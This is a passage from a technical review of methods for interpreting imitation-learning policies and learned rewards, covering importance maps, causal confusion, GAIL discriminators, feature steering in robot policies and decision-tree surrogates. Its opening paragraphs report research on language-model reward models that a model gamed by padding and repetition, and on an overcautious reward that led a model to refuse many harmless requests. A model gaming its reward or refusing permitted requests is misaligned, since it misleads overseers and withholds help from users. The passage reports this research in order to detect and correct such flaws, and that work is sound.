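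Here $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ for response $\tau$ to prompt $x$, $\omega_i$ is that feature's fixed weight and $c$ is a constant. This form has much of the convenience of the old linear models, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Beigi and colleagues gave a language model the passages that most activated each feature and had it name the feature.

They applied the method to rewards with known flaws. For a reward that favoured long responses, they found 22 suspicious features in four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. The combined contribution of these features was higher for a response that exploited the flaw than for an ordinary one in about 88% of random pairs, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. When they trained a language model with a penalty on the suspicious features of an overcautious reward,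 it refused 8.2% of harmless requests instead of 23.4%. This suggests that the features influence behaviour and are more than plausible labels.

To decide which features were suspicious, the method needed 100 to 500 examples of responses that exploited the flaw being investigated. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against unexpected flaws. In the Seaquest case, for instance, the researchers would first have had to suspect the score display. The demonstrators were also language models, which produced as many responses as the researchers wanted. The reconstruction improved until there were about 50,000 pairs, an amount of data that few human demonstrators could supply.

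When the true reward is unknown, researchers can partly check a fitted reward by instructing the demonstrator to prioritise a goal and seeing whether the fitted weights change accordingly. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted language models' choices with a readable model of polite speech that has separate weights for being informative and being kind. Telling the language models to prioritise one of these goals shifted the fitted weights in the expected direction. The same check would work for an adversarially learned reward if the demonstrator could follow instructions, such as a taxi driver asked to avoid motorways for a week. But researchers can predict only the direction of the change from an instruction, so the check can't confirm that the weights have the right size.

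## Experiments that change the input, the demonstrations or the network

An importance map that marks the railway station suggests that the station affects which way the policy goes. To test this, a researcher has to change something and see whether the policy's choice changes. Researchers have tried changing the policy's input, the demonstrations it learns from, and the activity inside its network. These changes test different claims, and all of them can mislead by creating conditions that never arise in ordinary use.

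### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use importance maps to explain game-playing policies. The policies came from reinforcement learning, but the maps work the same way on an imitator. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used such maps as evidence for claims about a policy, with 46 claims in all. Every claim treated the marked areas as what the policy was focusing on, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three came with further evidence. For one of these, a map suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man policy had memorised positions, so the researchers added a pellet beside its usual route, and the policy went past without eating it.

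Some other claims were hard to test. One paper reported that a policy had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would refute that. Atrey and colleagues recommend that a claim name the marked objects, what the policy has learned to recognise in them, and the behaviour that should result.

They then tested three claims of this form on policies for Breakout and for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Toybox draws the picture from the altered state, so the picture always shows a possible game.

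A popular claim about Breakout is that the policy learns to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. The maps mark the tunnel strongly. If the policy recognises tunnels, the marking should move with the bricks when the whole pattern shifts sideways. Instead, the tunnel became less important when the researchers moved the bricks left and more important when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the original pattern.

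In Amidar, the maps marked the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's character, perhaps because the policy used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it fixed, or made it count down from 3,000. Each change altered the policy's reward, usually because the character died early, so the policy did depend on the display. But the importance that the maps assigned to the display followed nearly the same course as before in every case. For one type of map, the correlation between the change in importance and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the map correctly marked the score as important but gave almost no information about how it affected the policy.

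The last claim was that the policy responds more to enemies near the character. In maps made by blurring parts of the picture during recorded play, nearer enemies were somewhat more important, with correlations between distance and importance of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlation disappeared for four of them and weakened to −0.13 for the fifth. The original correlations probably reflected something else that tends to happen when enemies are near.

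Atrey and colleagues conclude that importance maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't establish them. The evidence supports this, though two of the three tests measured the maps and not the behaviour. In Breakout, the researchers could have counted how often the ball went to the relocated tunnel. Without that count, we can't tell whether the policy failed to recognise the tunnel or aimed correctly while the map changed for other reasons. The policy had trained on a nearly deterministic game and had probably met few tunnels in unusual places, so "aims at tunnels" could still be a fair description of its ordinary play.

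### Masked inputs

Most importance maps come from cruder changes, such as greying out, blurring or zeroing part of the input. Atrey and colleagues point out that these changes produce images the game could never generate, and that the network's output may not be well defined for such images.

Suppose two taxi policies agree on every real traffic map, and both give "northeast" a probability of 0.30 at a certain corner. A researcher masks the area around the station, leaving a hole without cars or passengers in a busy city. One network now gives northeast 0.10 and the other 0.35. Training never compared either output with anything a driver did, so both depend on how the networks happen to extrapolate. The station would seem to make northeast much more likely under the first policy and slightly less likely under the second, although the two policies behave identically on real maps.

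A more natural change would be to replace the traffic around the station with traffic recorded there at the same hour on another day. But this would be what Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, one that changes more than the researcher intended. Speed, traffic volume and pick-ups change together in a real city, so replacing only the speeds may create an impossible combination. Replacing all the statistics avoids this, but the result can't show which of them mattered.

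Another remedy is to train on masked data, so that masks are no longer unfamiliar.

### Removing demonstrations and retraining

In *Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) set out to find which parts of the demonstrations a learner needs. Their method, R2RISE, applies the random masking of RISE to a whole set of demonstrations.

1. The program arranges the demonstrations in a grid, with one row for each trajectory, and hides a random set of cells.
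2. It trains a new policy from scratch on the frames that remain.
3. The policy plays the game several times, and the program averages the returns, meaning the points earned.
4. The program adds this average to the score of every cell that the mask left visible, then starts again with another mask.

The importance of a frame $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar R\big(\pi_{\mathcal D\odot m_i}\big)\,m_i(\lambda)$$

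where $\mathcal D$ is the set of demonstrations, $m_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the frame and 0 if it hides it, $\bar R$ is the average return of the policy trained on what remains, $N$ is the number of masks and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the share of frames that a mask keeps. If 50 of 100 masks keep a frame and the resulting policies average 30 points, the frame scores 30. It matters only if policies trained without it do worse.

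The demonstrator was a program trained by reinforcement learning to play Breakout and BeamRider, a shooting game. Zheng and colleagues recorded 20 trajectories of 1,000 frames for each learner and divided each trajectory into 100 snippets of ten frames. They tested behaviour cloning and GAIL with masks that removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data. They used 100 masks at each masking level for each of five random seeds, and each trained policy played 20 games. They also covered displays such as the score so that the learners couldn't exploit them.

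This design requires training 2,500 policies for one learner in one game, or 10,000 for both learners in both games. SpatialRISE also used thousands of masks on the taxi data, but it only had to run one trained network on each masked input. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that R2RISE is impractical for a model that takes days to train.

To show that frames differ in importance, the researchers first trained ten policies on random selections from the same demonstrations, and the best did far better than the worst. This is weak evidence because the selections may also have differed in size and two policies trained on identical data can differ by luck. The researchers trained only one policy per mask, which they list as a limitation. Luck also affects the importance maps, since the scores for 2,000 snippets come from only 100 masks.

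A better test compared policies trained on the most important frames with policies trained on the same number of the least important ones. In BeamRider, the important frames always gave better results, by a small margin with little data and a larger one with more. In Breakout, they gave much better results with up to 60% of the data, but performance fluctuated beyond that. Zheng and colleagues suspect that half the data was enough for Breakout and that the additional frames did harm. Noise could also explain the fluctuation, because the two selections overlap more as they grow, sharing three quarters of their frames at 80% of the data.

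The top-scoring frames showed enemies being destroyed in BeamRider and the ball bouncing off the bricks, walls and paddle in Breakout. This is plausible, but bounces make up most of Breakout, and the researchers warn against treating such patterns as a global explanation.

The importance maps of behaviour cloning and GAIL looked similar, and most cells differed only slightly after the researchers scaled both maps to the same range. However, two nearly uniform maps would give the same result. The researchers also trained GAIL on frames selected using each map. Frames from the behaviour cloning map worked about as well as those from the GAIL map, and both worked better than random frames. An engineer could therefore use behaviour cloning, which is less demanding to train, to find useful demonstrations for GAIL.

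The similarity also suggests that the maps mainly describe the demonstrations. R2RISE averages over many policies, none of which would be deployed, so a high score for a frame doesn't show what the deployed policy does in that situation. The method also needs a return. A taxi driver's true reward is unknown, so researchers would have to substitute a measure such as hourly earnings or how well the policy matches withheld records, and the map would then explain success by that measure.

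### Causal confusion

A policy can perform worse when its input contains more information. The main example in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy learns by behaviour cloning from pictures of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same pictures with the dashboard covered. The second policy drives better. In the recordings, the light is on during most of the frames in which the driver is braking, so the first policy can predict braking from the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road. When it drives for itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the policy doesn't brake.

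An importance map of the first policy would mark the light. The map would explain the network faithfully, but it would reverse cause and effect if read as an explanation of the driver.

To produce this error deliberately, de Haan and colleagues added the demonstrator's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong, where it appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies predicted withheld demonstrations almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action lowered the prediction error but made the policy play worse.

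The researchers also cite a driving study in which a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.49 collisions to the other's 3.38. Collision counts varied widely, but the number of interventions also more than doubled. An explanation of a driver must predict withheld choices, but a policy can do this for the wrong reasons.

Statistics on the recordings don't solve the problem. In the MountainCar task, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the policy had three inputs. The following table shows how many bits of information each input shares with the demonstrator's action.

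| Input | Shared with the action | Shared once the previous state and action are known |
|---|---|---|
| First real cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second real cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (not a cause) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

The previous action looks more important than one of the real causes. Once we account for the past, all three inputs look irrelevant, because the past almost completely determines the present state. An experimenter would have to set the brake light by hand and see whether the driver reacts.

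De Haan and colleagues automated a similar experiment. They trained one network to act on any subset of the inputs:

$$\pi_G(X) = f\big([X\odot G,\; G]\big)$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks which inputs to keep and which to hide. The network receives $G$ as well as the masked inputs, so it can distinguish a hidden value from a real zero, and it was trained with such masks throughout. This avoids the main problem with masking an ordinary network. The program then tries different subsets of inputs in the game, weights each input according to the returns, and keeps the best-performing subset. In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it found the true causes within tens of episodes. For Atari, it first had to compress each picture into 30 to 50 separate factors. It then matched a policy whose input lacked the distracting number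 in two games out of three.

GAIL did not seem to suffer from causal confusion on Hopper, where its performance with and without the previous action did not differ significantly, although it needed about 1,500 episodes of practice. It may be less vulnerable because its policy acts in the environment during training. A driving policy that braked only when the brake light was already on would produce trajectories without braking, which the discriminator could easily recognise. But Hopper was the only task that allowed this comparison, because GAIL played no better than chance on the Atari games. Similar performance also doesn't prove that the policy ignored the previous action, since it may have used it in harmless ways.

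Models that receive a history are particularly prone to causal confusion. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a common form, which it calls the copycat problem, in which the distracting information is the previous action. A taxi model with memory could likewise learn to keep going in the same direction. The evidence that memory helps TrajGAIL is less open to this objection than a prediction score would be, because Zhang and colleagues compared whole simulated searches with real ones.

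### Irrelevant features in GAIL discriminators

Learned rewards can also depend on irrelevant features. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that Tien and co-workers found this in rewards learned from preference comparisons in three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons. GAIL adds another possible cause, because its discriminator is trained to recognise the demonstrator's recordings by any features that help.

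Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this with simulated robot arms. People controlled an arm to record 100 demonstrations of each task, and the discriminator judged one camera image at a time. At first it can distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's attempts by whether the arm is doing the task. As the learner improves, that difference disappears, and the discriminator has to rely on any others that remain.

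One task was to lift a red block, and a second version added two irrelevant blocks to the table. The researchers report that discriminators memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. Such a discriminator can give a high score regardless of what the arm is doing.

Żołna and colleagues tested this by starting the learner's practice episodes from the same arrangements as the demonstrations. The discriminator could then no longer use the positions to tell the two apart, and GAIL performed much better. They also tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations. Its outputs were near 1 for the demonstrations it had trained on but below 0.5 for the new ones, which means it classified the new demonstrations as the learner's behaviour.

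Their remedy, TRAIL, uses the first few frames of each episode, before the arm has done anything useful. A discriminator that can tell the demonstrator from the learner in these frames must be using irrelevant details, so training discourages it from doing so. The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. The GAIL version in the table also ends practice episodes early once they go well, so that the discriminator gets fewer examples of success from the learner.

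| Method | Red block only | Two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 165 | about 30 |
| TRAIL | about 155 | about 180 |

TRAIL also depended on random changes to the images, such as brightness and cropping. Without them, it scored only about 10 with the extra blocks. Still, the difference between 30 and 180 is large, and the experiment with matching arrangements directly supports the proposed cause. An importance map of the GAIL discriminator might well have marked the extra blocks. A reader who thought the map described the demonstrator would have concluded that people care where those blocks lie.

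The study also shows that we can infer little about a reward from the success of the policy trained on it. The researchers replaced the discriminator with a rule that gives 1 to every demonstration frame and 0 to every learner frame. This rule contains no information about what the arm should do, but on the simple task it still produced about half of TRAIL's reward, probably because the learning algorithm also trained on stored demonstrations.

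A researcher can probe a discriminator more directly by varying one input. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) did this with a GAIL discriminator for a table game in which each player moves a magnetic peg to hit a ball. They took situations from the demonstrator's play, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and recorded the discriminator's score. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1.0. This is the expected result, because the demonstrator was a program whose training had included a reward for staying near the ball.

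However, the discriminator's output changed only from 0.52 to 0.50 over the whole range of distances, which a rank correlation does not show because it ignores the size of a change. The learner ended up waiting in the centre of the board. Sohm and colleagues point out that the demonstrator's commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the learner's were at its limit of 1.0 in almost every step. The discriminator may have told the two apart mainly by speed. Varying the speed of the commands in the same way would have shown whether distance or speed had the larger effect.

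### Changing features inside the policy network

Changing an input shows whether the output depends on it, but not what the network does in between. Since 2025, several groups have looked for meaningful features inside robot policies and altered them while the robot runs. Most of this work concerns vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers typically start from a model that already processes images and text and train it by supervised imitation of recorded robot trajectories.

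Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with individual neurons. The output of one type of layer in these networks is a sum:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ for the input $x$, and $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron contributes. Because the model once produced text, the researchers could identify the words that each $w_i$ makes more likely. They grouped neurons whose words related to a concept such as slowness, and held those neurons' activity at a chosen value during a run.

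Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, used a sparse autoencoder to split the activity into features. They listed concepts in advance, such as "the arm goes down next", and named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true almost every time the feature was active. The name also had to hold on episodes not used to choose it. They then clamped the feature, holding it at a high value throughout a run, and checked whether the robot moved in the way the name described.

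Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, changed much more at once. They recorded a network's activity while the robot did one task, then pasted it into the same network while the robot faced a different task with a different instruction.

| Study | Policy | Change | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, simulated | "Fast" neurons held active | 28% more movement on average | "Slow" neurons held active |
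| Ahmed and colleagues | OpenVLA | One named feature clamped | 92–100% of steps in the named direction, for 12 of 14 motion concepts | 0–25% without the clamp |
| Grant and colleagues | π0.5, simulated | Activity from another task | Movement resembled the other task in 99.6% of cases | Chance level for a random change of equal size |
| Grant and colleagues | π0.5, real arm | Activity from another task | Other task performed in 26 of 26 and 18 of 26 runs | 0 of 24 and 0 of 25 without the change |

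The neuron results are the most mixed. The 28% figure comes from comparing two altered policies, so it doesn't show whether "fast" sped the robot up or "slow" slowed it down. The effect varied widely between settings and was slightly negative in at least one. On a real arm, altering "low" neurons lowered the path and altering "slow" neurons reduced the speed, but altering "high" or "fast" neurons had little effect. Altering random neurons also had little effect, which is reassuring. In the speed test, however, the robot carried out only the unaltered policy's movements, and the researchers compared what the altered versions would have done at each step.

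The evidence from Ahmed and colleagues is stronger because they used each feature's name to predict its effect before the test, a single feature was enough to steer the arm, and random features of equal size did not steer it. However, a feature that means "about to go down" lies close to the output. Clamping it shows that the network moves the arm through this feature, but not why the network lowers the arm. A clamp also has much the same weakness as a mask, since no ordinary run holds a feature at a high value at every step.

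Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies replay movements tied to fixed positions in space. When they moved an object 10 to 15 centimetres on the real table and pasted in the network's activity from before the move, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs. But they pasted the activity into what appear to be the last two layers of the part that generates movements, at every time step. By then, the network has turned the scene into something close to a motor command, so pasting in that activity would repeat the old movement even if the policy had originally found the object by sight. Without the pasted activity, the arm went to the moved object. The experiment shows where the network holds the movement plan but doesn't explain how the network makes it.

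Other results in the same study show why an intervention is necessary, because information can be present in a network without having much effect on what it does. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the activity of each network that takes language input with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of these policies succeeded in 96% of runs on a set of object-moving tasks when it received no instruction.

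The effects of switching a feature off also need careful interpretation. In most layers of two of the five robot models, removing a single feature cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more in at least 40% of the combinations of feature and task. Removing a feature labelled "bowl" might cause this drop because the bowl matters or because the network breaks down without the feature. In other cases, removal had no effect, perhaps because several features carried the same information. Steering the robot towards a specific, predicted behaviour is therefore better evidence for a feature's label than making the robot fail.

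It is also uncertain how general the features are. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and co-workers earlier classed at most one feature in ten as general, and most of the rest were active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging the activity over all parts of the input before looking for features. Grant and colleagues found that such averaging can be harmful. When they replaced π0.5's activity with a reconstruction from averaged data, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance.

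All of these policies learned by supervised imitation, so the results don't directly show what adversarial training produces. The closest adversarial example is InfoGAIL's driving policy, whose driving style changes when a person changes its latent code. But its designers added that code as an input, whereas the robot studies looked for features that emerged during training. Sohm and colleagues intervened on a network trained by GAIL, but they changed the discriminator's input, not its internal activity.

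The taxi policy in xGAIL would be convenient for the full experiment because the network is small and its code and data are public. A researcher could look for a feature that is active when many taxis are waiting at a station, check it on days not used to find it, and then raise it to levels that occur in real records. If the policy avoids queues, moves towards the station should become less likely even when the rest of the input stays the same.

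## Simpler models that copy a network, and how well they copy it

Moving an object or clamping a feature tests one claim about a policy at a time. A surrogate model is meant to describe the whole policy. Like the network, it gives an action for every situation, but a person can read it from beginning to end. Its reliability as an explanation depends on how closely it copies the network, which is harder to measure than it seems.

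Most experiments of this kind copy policies trained on a known reward. None of the policies in the following experiments came from GAIL or AIRL, so the results extend to adversarial imitation only by inference. The basic method transfers easily because it needs only the network's outputs, but methods that also use the reward are harder to transfer.

### Making a surrogate

For the policy network of a Shenzhen taxi driver, the procedure would be as follows.

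1. A program runs the policy in a simulated city and records each state together with the network's action.
2. The researcher describes each state with features that people understand, such as the number of pick-ups to the northeast or the distance to the station.
3. An algorithm fits a simple model to these records. CART, the usual algorithm for decision trees, tries thresholds on every feature, keeps the question that best separates the actions, and repeats this in each branch until the tree reaches a size limit.
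4. The researcher compares the tree's actions with the network's on states that the algorithm didn't use.

A decision tree might first check whether it is after five o'clock and whether more than ten taxis are waiting at the station. A rule list checks similar conditions in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies determines the output. A short program may also contain arithmetic, such as a weighted sum of speed and distance.

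*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes another kind of simpler model, a graph in which each node stands for a group of similar states and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another. Such a graph could show that the policy circles the market for a while and then heads for the station, which a tree can't show because it describes only single decisions.

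The features in step 2 limit what any surrogate can reveal. If the network responds to something that isn't one of those features, the tree can only use features that correlate with it.

### What a match rate leaves out

A surrogate's fidelity is its match rate with the network, here over a set of states $S$:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\pi_{\text{surrogate}}(s)=\pi_{\text{network}}(s)\}$$

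If disagreements occur independently, even a simpler model with 98% fidelity has only a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of matching the network on 100 steps in a row. A taxi search in Shenzhen averages only 11 steps, which raises the chance to 80%, but one search in five would still contain a move that differs from the network's.

Disagreements usually aren't independent, because errors compound, as they do in behaviour cloning. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a copy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states its teacher visits can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts for $T$ steps itself. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent.

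Taxi policies choose actions at random, so counting how often a copy's actions match the network's can be misleading. At a corner where the network goes east with probability 0.3 and west with probability 0.7, a perfect copy that samples its actions independently agrees with the network in only 58% of cases (0.3² + 0.7²). A tree that always goes west agrees in 70%, even though it leaves out the eastward trips. Researchers should instead compare the action probabilities, for instance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

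Fidelity also measures only how closely the tree matches the network, not how well it predicts the driver. Suppose that, on a driver's withheld turns, the network is right 60% of the time and the tree matches the network 90% of the time. The tree could then be right anywhere from 50% to 70% of the time. At 70%, it would predict the driver better than the network does, because it would be right every time it differed from the network.

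### Learning from the copy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy for compounding errors is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. The teacher acts, and the program fits a first copy to the recorded states and actions.
2. The copy acts, and the program records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The teacher states what it would have done in each of these states.
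4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, fits a new copy, and returns to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, the program keeps the copy that does best in a test.

One test of DAgger used a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person demonstrated the steering, and the copy was a linear formula. Adding more of the person's laps didn't help, because the laps were all similar and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the copy stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, copies trained without DAgger often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger gave the copies examples of how to get free.

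With DAgger, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. The total loss in performance also depends on $u$, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ grows with the length of the run, and the advantage over ordinary copying may disappear.

DAgger works better for copying a network than for copying a person, because a program can query a network as often as needed, while a taxi driver can't say what he would have done in 100,000 situations he never faced. The simulator DAgger needs is also already available, since adversarial imitation trains its policy in one. But the copy's mistakes may lead it to places where neither the driver nor the policy ever went. The network's outputs there are as arbitrary as its outputs on masked maps, and a tree that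 copies them faithfully will make them look like the driver's habits.

### VIPER: more weight where mistakes are costly

DAgger gives equal weight to every disagreement between the copy and its teacher. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a long corridor to show why this can fail. The teacher walks left and, just before the end, turns off to collect a reward of, say, 300. A reward of 299.5 lies at the far right. A copy that always goes right earns 299.5 but disagrees with the teacher in almost every state. A copy that always goes left has much higher fidelity, since it disagrees in only one state, yet it misses the turn and earns nothing.

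Their method, VIPER, gives each state a weight that measures how much the worst action there would cost:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward that the teacher can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the total it can expect when it chooses the action itself. If the best turn at a junction is worth 10 and the worst is worth 9.5, VIPER's weight for that state is $10 - 9.5 = 0.5$. If the worst turn instead leads onto a motorway and is worth only 2, the weight is 8.

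1. The teacher acts in the first round, and the latest tree acts in every later round. The program labels each state they reach with the teacher's action and adds it to the collection.
2. The program draws a training set from the whole collection, picking states with probability proportional to their weights. It would pick the motorway junction 16 times as often as the harmless one.
3. CART fits a tree to this training set.
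4. After many rounds (80 in the main experiment), the program keeps the tree that performs best.

The main experiment used Atari Pong. The table lists the number of nodes (questions and final answers) in the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER produces smaller trees, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that even smaller trees could perform as well. A tree with 769 nodes is too large to understand as a whole, though if it is balanced, each decision can be explained in eight or nine questions. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to score 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

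Another reason the Pong tree is a weak explanation of its teacher is that the network received pictures, while the tree received seven numbers for the ball and the paddle. If the network had relied on some irrelevant detail of the picture, the tree could have played just as well without containing any sign of that detail. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies whose safety they could prove, and for that purpose it doesn't matter how the network worked.

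Small models can't copy some networks well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER's trees perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the teacher well. A poor result then means that the policy doesn't reduce to a few questions about the available features.

### Costs when there is no reward

VIPER's weights depend on a reward, which is unknown for a taxi driver. Several substitutes for this reward are possible when the teacher learned by adversarial imitation.

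The simplest comes from Bastani and colleagues, who used it for networks that provide no $Q$ values. They set $Q(s,a)$ to the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the action. If $V$ is the value of the likeliest action, the weight becomes

$$w(s) = \ln\frac{\max_a \pi(a|s)}{\min_a \pi(a|s)}$$

If a state's two actions have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, its weight is 0.85. If they have probabilities 0.98 and 0.02, the weight is 3.9, so the program draws the second state between four and five times as often. The justification is that a noisily optimal agent avoids an action more strongly the more reward it would lose by taking it.

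This assumption fits AIRL, which models the demonstrator this way. It fits GAIL less well, because Ho and Ermon gave the entropy term no weight in most of their experiments. A driver who always takes the same one of two streets would also produce a high weight, even if the other street is just as good. The weight also depends on the least likely of a taxi policy's nine actions. Whether the network gives that action a probability of 0.001 or 0.00001 makes a large difference to the weight, and the records hardly constrain that probability.

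A second option is to calculate $Q$ from the learned reward. Potential shaping doesn't change the weights, because it subtracts the same potential from $V(s)$ and from every $Q(s,a)$. Multiplying the reward by a positive number scales all the weights equally. But the learned reward may add little. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that every reward under which an entropy-maximising policy is optimal gives the same differences in value between actions, which equal the differences between the logarithms of their probabilities. A perfectly trained AIRL reward would therefore give the same weights as the simpler method. With a perfectly trained GAIL reward, the weights would depend on the arbitrary scores of actions that nobody took.

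An outside measure such as earnings avoids these problems. Pan's dissertation estimated how much income each action was worth to Shenzhen drivers, and those estimates could serve as $Q$. The tree would then be most accurate where the choice of action most affects income, which would suit a new driver who wants to earn more. It could miss a habit that costs the driver no money, such as drifting towards home late in the shift. A researcher who wants to describe habits might do better with equal weights and a larger tree. Fitting trees with different weights would show which of their main branches depend on the weighting.

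Without a reward, researchers also can't test a surrogate in the usual way, by how many points it scores. They could instead borrow the adversarial method and train a new discriminator to tell the surrogate's runs from the network's. If the discriminator did no better than chance on new runs, the surrogate and the network would be visiting much the same states and taking the same actions there about equally often. This test would detect compounding errors that researchers would miss if they only measured how often the surrogate matches the network's actions in states the network visits.

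### Shapley values and SILVER

Some newer methods try to build a global explanation from local ones. SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025, *From Explainability to Interpretability*) starts with Shapley values, which also underlie the SHAP method that Zhao and Liang applied to taxi routes. Shapley values come from the theory of how to divide a team's earnings fairly among its members. In an explanation, they divide credit for the network's output among the input features.

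Suppose a policy goes northeast with probability 0.60 when it knows both the pick-ups and the traffic. The probability is 0.40 with the pick-ups alone, 0.30 with the traffic alone and 0.20 with neither. If the pick-ups come first, they add 0.20, and if they come after the traffic, they add 0.30. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The value for traffic is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, which is 0.15. Together the two values account for the whole rise from 0.20 to 0.60. With $n$ features, the formula averages over every order in which they could arrive:

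$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features, $C$ is a group of features that doesn't include $i$, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known.

A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, so Li and colleagues define $v(C)$ as the network's average output over the states that the policy visits and that match the known features. This avoids the impossible inputs that masking creates. But a feature the network ignores, such as the time of day, can share the credit with a correlated feature that it uses, such as traffic.

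SILVER then turns the local values into a rule.

1. The program collects states from 100 runs of the policy and calculates the Shapley value of every feature in each state.
2. It sorts these lists of values into as many clusters as there are actions.
3. For each pair of clusters, it looks for points about equally far from both centres, where the policy is presumably undecided.
4. It looks up the states that those points came from and fits a straight boundary through them.

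Li and colleagues tested SILVER on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, with three networks that had learned by different algorithms. For one of them, the rule is to push left whenever

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot\theta - 0.018 > 0$$

and otherwise to push right. The symbols stand for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. A pole falling to the right makes the sum negative, so the cart moves right to catch it. The rules for all three networks earned the maximum of 500 points in every test. CartPole is an easy task, though, and in a variant of it Bastani and colleagues needed only a single question to earn full marks.

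The other test was MountainCar, the hill-climbing task, where two of the three rules scored higher than their networks. A rule that outscores its network must behave differently from it, so these two rules are not exact descriptions of their networks, although Li and colleagues count the higher scores as a success.

Readable policies also have the practical advantage that anyone can check them, as the published MountainCar rules show. One of the two better-scoring rules pushes left if $0.35x - \dot{x} - 0.3$ is positive. In the standard version of the task, the position $x$ lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity $\dot{x}$ between −0.07 and 0.07, so the expression is always negative. The car would always push right, which isn't enough to get it up the hill. The other better-scoring rule has the same fault. The formulas may refer to rescaled inputs or contain a misprint, but as printed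 they can't have produced the reported scores.

### SILVER on Atari games

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends SILVER to games with 9 and 18 actions. With so many clusters, the nearest cluster no longer reliably shows which action the network would take at a boundary. The method therefore labels each boundary state with the action the network outputs, then fits a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression to the labelled states.

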